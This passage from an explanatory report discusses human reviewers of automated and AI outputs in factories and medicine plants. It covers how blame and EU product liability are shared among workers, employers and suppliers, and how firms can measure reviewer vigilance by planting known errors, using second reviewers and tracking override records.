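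Formal rules can produce the same effect. Elish explains that certification standards treat an aircraft autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the only recorded malfunction is the pilot's. A kettle factory could create a similar situation with a written procedure stating that the operator verifies every result from the inspection camera. Any dented kettle that reached a customer would then count as the operator's error, even if the camera had missed the dent.

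Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its technicians could not see. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. A plant is probably less likely to blame the wrong person if it investigates before naming a cause. Elish's cases come mostly from American news coverage and official reports, so they show that misplaced blame happens but not how often.

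### The case for one answerable person

The Therac-25 accidents also show the opposite danger. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to say who was responsible for what. If five people each approve part of a batch record, each may assume that somebody else has asked why the cooling valve failed twice. A single named person has a reason to ask and can also resist pressure better, because a sales manager who wants the batch shipped has to persuade someone who will personally have to justify the release. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

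A firm can keep this advantage and still avoid a crumple zone by holding people responsible for what they control. The worker on the line would be responsible for examining items carefully and reporting doubts honestly. A quality manager with the power to change the threshold, the staffing and the hourly target would be responsible for whether the review catches errors. If the firm holds only the worker responsible, that person cannot fix the most likely causes of failure.

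### Liability of the worker, the employer and the supplier

Blame and legal liability often fall on different people. Suppose a kettle with a cracked base passes inspection and scalds a customer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes the manufacturer pay if the kettle was defective, even if nobody at the factory was careless. The text published by the Council of the European Union does not list a careful human check as a defence. The directive places liability on businesses such as manufacturers and importers, so the inspector who passed the kettle owes nothing under it. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

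The new directive also counts software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. If defective control software makes a robot injure a worker, the worker can claim against the manufacturers of both the robot and the software. A voice assistant that controls a machine can count as a component of that machine if the machine's manufacturer supplies or authorises the assistant.

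Suppliers cannot easily avoid liability by blaming an inattentive human. The European Parliament and Council state that reasonably foreseeable use includes a machine user's lack of concentration, and that a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. If a colleague presses the stop button too late, the manufacturer of a defective robot still owes the injured worker full compensation. A court may reduce the amount if the injured worker was also at fault, so the person supervising the robot may receive less than a passer-by with the same injury.

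The directive does little for the factory itself, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes property used exclusively for work. If an assistant's wrong command wrecks a press, the factory has to rely on its contract with the supplier. That contract may require the user to check every command, but such a clause cannot reduce what the supplier owes an injured person. It is less clear how the directive applies to a wrong sentence in an LLM's draft, because the directive covers AI software but not information. A patient harmed by a defective medicine could avoid that question by claiming against the drug maker for the medicine itself.

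Claims that an employer used a sound AI tool carelessly fall mostly under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 the European Parliament split over reviving it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm like other manufacturers, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

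Whether an employer may discipline a reviewer or recover money from them also depends on national law. Workers can face criminal charges too. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. Elish notes that the car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that automatic braking that might have prevented the collision was switched off.

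Firms may worry that testing their reviewers will create evidence against them. Under the new directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a claimant under the directive does not have to prove carelessness, so a poor test result adds little to a claim about a cracked kettle. It could matter more in a negligence case, especially if the firm knew the result and changed nothing.

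### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to mix items with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security has long done this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage.

Suppose a quality specialist approves an AI tool's risk ratings for deviations, and the firm plants wrong ratings among them. If the specialist misses a share *m* of such errors, independently of each other, the chance of catching all *n* of them is

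(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If *m* is 5% and *n* is 59, the chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A specialist who misses 5% or more of such errors would therefore catch all 59 less than one time in 20. If the specialist does catch them all, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 5%.

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
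|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A specialist who misses just one of 59 planted errors could still be missing about 8% of errors overall. With one miss, the firm would need 93 planted errors to show a miss rate of 5% or less. When many people take the test, some may also pass by luck. If 20 specialists each miss 5% of errors, on average about one of them will catch all 59.

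If the specialist handles 200 ratings a day and the firm plants two errors among them, planting 59 errors takes 30 working days and planting 299 takes 150, or about seven months. Combining several people's results is faster but can be misleading. If ten specialists get six planted errors each and miss three in total, the team's miss rate is 5%, but one specialist may have missed all three, which is half of the six they were given.

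The firm also has to count how often reviewers reject correct outputs. Somebody who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The calculation applies only to errors like the planted ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, reviewers caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts. If 50 of the 59 planted errors are mistyped numbers and nine are wrong risk ratings, a perfect score shows only that the specialist misses at most about 28% of wrong ratings.

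The AI tool's own past mistakes are the best source of realistic errors, but the firm has only the ones that somebody noticed. A test built from them may leave out the errors that reviewers always miss. Experts can fill part of this gap by inventing plausible errors. For the overheated anaesthetic, they could delete the sentence about the tank's earlier overheating from a correct report to test whether reviewers notice the omission.

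The difficulty of the planted errors also matters. The FDA's draft guidance on injectable products recommends studying which particle sizes trained people reliably detect. A firm could similarly test its planted errors on a few experts and include some that the experts only sometimes catch.

The test can also change the behaviour it measures. If one item in 500 has a real error and the firm plants errors in one of every 50, errors become about 11 times as common, and reviewers will probably stay more alert. This helps while the planting continues, because reviewers get practice and a reason to look carefully. But if the firm stops after a good result, that result no longer describes how well reviewers catch errors.

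Planted errors need safeguards. A faulty vial that a reviewer passes must not reach a patient, so a separate check has to remove it before packing. For documents, the firm should use copies, because a deliberate error in a genuine batch record would damage the evidence the firm relies on. Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors and what happens to someone who misses one, but not when the errors will be planted.

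### How medicine plants test their visual inspectors

People who inspect injectable medicines by hand already take a formal version of this test. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) sets out an industry guide to it. New inspectors practise on kits of known defects, work alongside an experienced colleague and then take an exam with another kit. They should find all critical defects and a preset share of major ones, while rejecting no more than, for example, 5 to 10% of the good units. They repeat the exam at least every 12 months. After a second significant failure, they have another eye test and go back to the training kit. In the US, the FDA's draft guidance also calls for certified inspectors and formal training to reduce differences between them, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

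The exam should contain as many units as an inspector examines between two breaks. At ten seconds per vial for 30 minutes, that is 180 vials. If 10% are defective, an inspector who finds all 18 defects has shown a miss rate of no more than about 15%. The upper limit is higher for critical defects, because they are only some of the 18. An inspector would need four such exams to see more than 59 defects, which would take at least three years at the minimum frequency. The exam can therefore exclude clearly unsuitable people, but it cannot show that an inspector almost never misses a cracked vial.

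Specialists disagree about how the exam should account for fatigue. EU rules for sterile medicines require it to do so, and the industry guidance page *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)* calls testing at the end of a shift realistic but not mandatory. Posset and colleagues doubt that an exam can reproduce fatigue, because inspectors who fear for their jobs are nervous, and adrenaline counteracts tiredness. They say proper breaks should prevent fatigue. They recommend a break of at least five minutes after every 30 minutes of inspection, and no more than four hours of inspection in total.

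Their point about adrenaline is also a good argument for planting errors in daily work. An exam shows how well inspectors perform when they know they are being tested, which may be much better than they perform on an ordinary day. Inspection machines get more frequent checks. *FAQs concerning the visual inspection of Parenterals*, another industry page, describes a functional test of the machine before each start of work and preferably afterwards too.

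### A second reviewer for a sample

Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of. To find others, a firm can give a random sample of real cases to a second reviewer who does not know what the first one decided. Ideally, the second reviewer does not see the AI's output either, because it could mislead both reviewers in the same way.

Suppose two specialists review the same deviations. The first finds 20 wrong ratings and the second finds 18, and 15 of these are the same. The first specialist therefore found 15 of the second's 18, or 83%. If their chances of finding an error are independent, the estimated total is

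20 × 18 / 15 = 24.

Together the two specialists found 23 different errors, so about one probably escaped both. This estimate is probably too low, because an error that is hard for one specialist to find is usually hard for the other. If both learned the same mistaken rule in training, they will agree, and comparing their results won't reveal the mistake. Someone also has to settle the cases where they disagree, because the specialist who reported more errors may simply have rejected more correct ratings.

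*Effects of the Annex 1 draft on 100% inspection of Parenterals* explains that, under a draft of the EU rules for sterile medicines, finding a single critical defect in a later sample of accepted containers of injectable medicine would put the whole inspection in doubt. Finding no critical defects in the sample is much weaker evidence about whether the inspection was reliable.

### Clues from daily records

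Planting errors and reviewing cases twice cost time, so a firm will also want to use the data it already has.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate by reviewer and shift | Unusual differences between people with similar work | Whose decisions are right |
| Time per decision | Approvals too quick for the required check | Whether a slow reviewer was actually reading |
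| Trends across many cases | Patterns such as a site with no high ratings | Whether a particular decision was wrong |
| Refusals and their consequences | Whether refusing changes anything and what it costs the reviewer | Refusals that people were afraid to make |

The consultant Brice Dreamer tells O'Connell that managers should pay attention if reviewers suddenly take less time or stop correcting the AI. Either change could mean that the tool has improved or that people have stopped checking. Planting a few errors would help managers tell which.

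A lack of overrides may also be due to chance if a reviewer has handled few outputs. If reviewers normally override 2% of outputs, a reviewer with normal habits has a 13% chance of making no overrides in 100 outputs. With 300 outputs, the chance falls to 0.2%, and the manager has good reason to look into it. Comparisons between shifts are fair only if both get similar items.

Human reviewers can do worse on some days than their average results suggest. In a session summarised by Reuters Events, the founders of AITHENA reported that reviewers caught as few as 37% of errors on their worst days. The figure comes from the company's own experiment on medical, legal and regulatory review, so it may not apply to manufacturing, but it still gives plants a reason to compare results across days and shifts as well as between people.

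A firm can best judge a reviewer's actual authority from the record of refusals. For each refusal, it can note the reason, who made the next decision, whether the reviewer turned out to be right, and whether the delay affected the reviewer's pay or appraisal. If managers ship nine out of ten refused lots without re-examining them, the reviewers have little power. If managers re-examine the lots and find the reviewers were wrong nine times out of ten, the reviewers need better training. An empty record is harder to interpret, because there may have been nothing to refuse. The firm can then plant an error serious enough to justify stopping the line. If the reviewer notices it but lets the line run, the problem is the reviewer's lack of authority.
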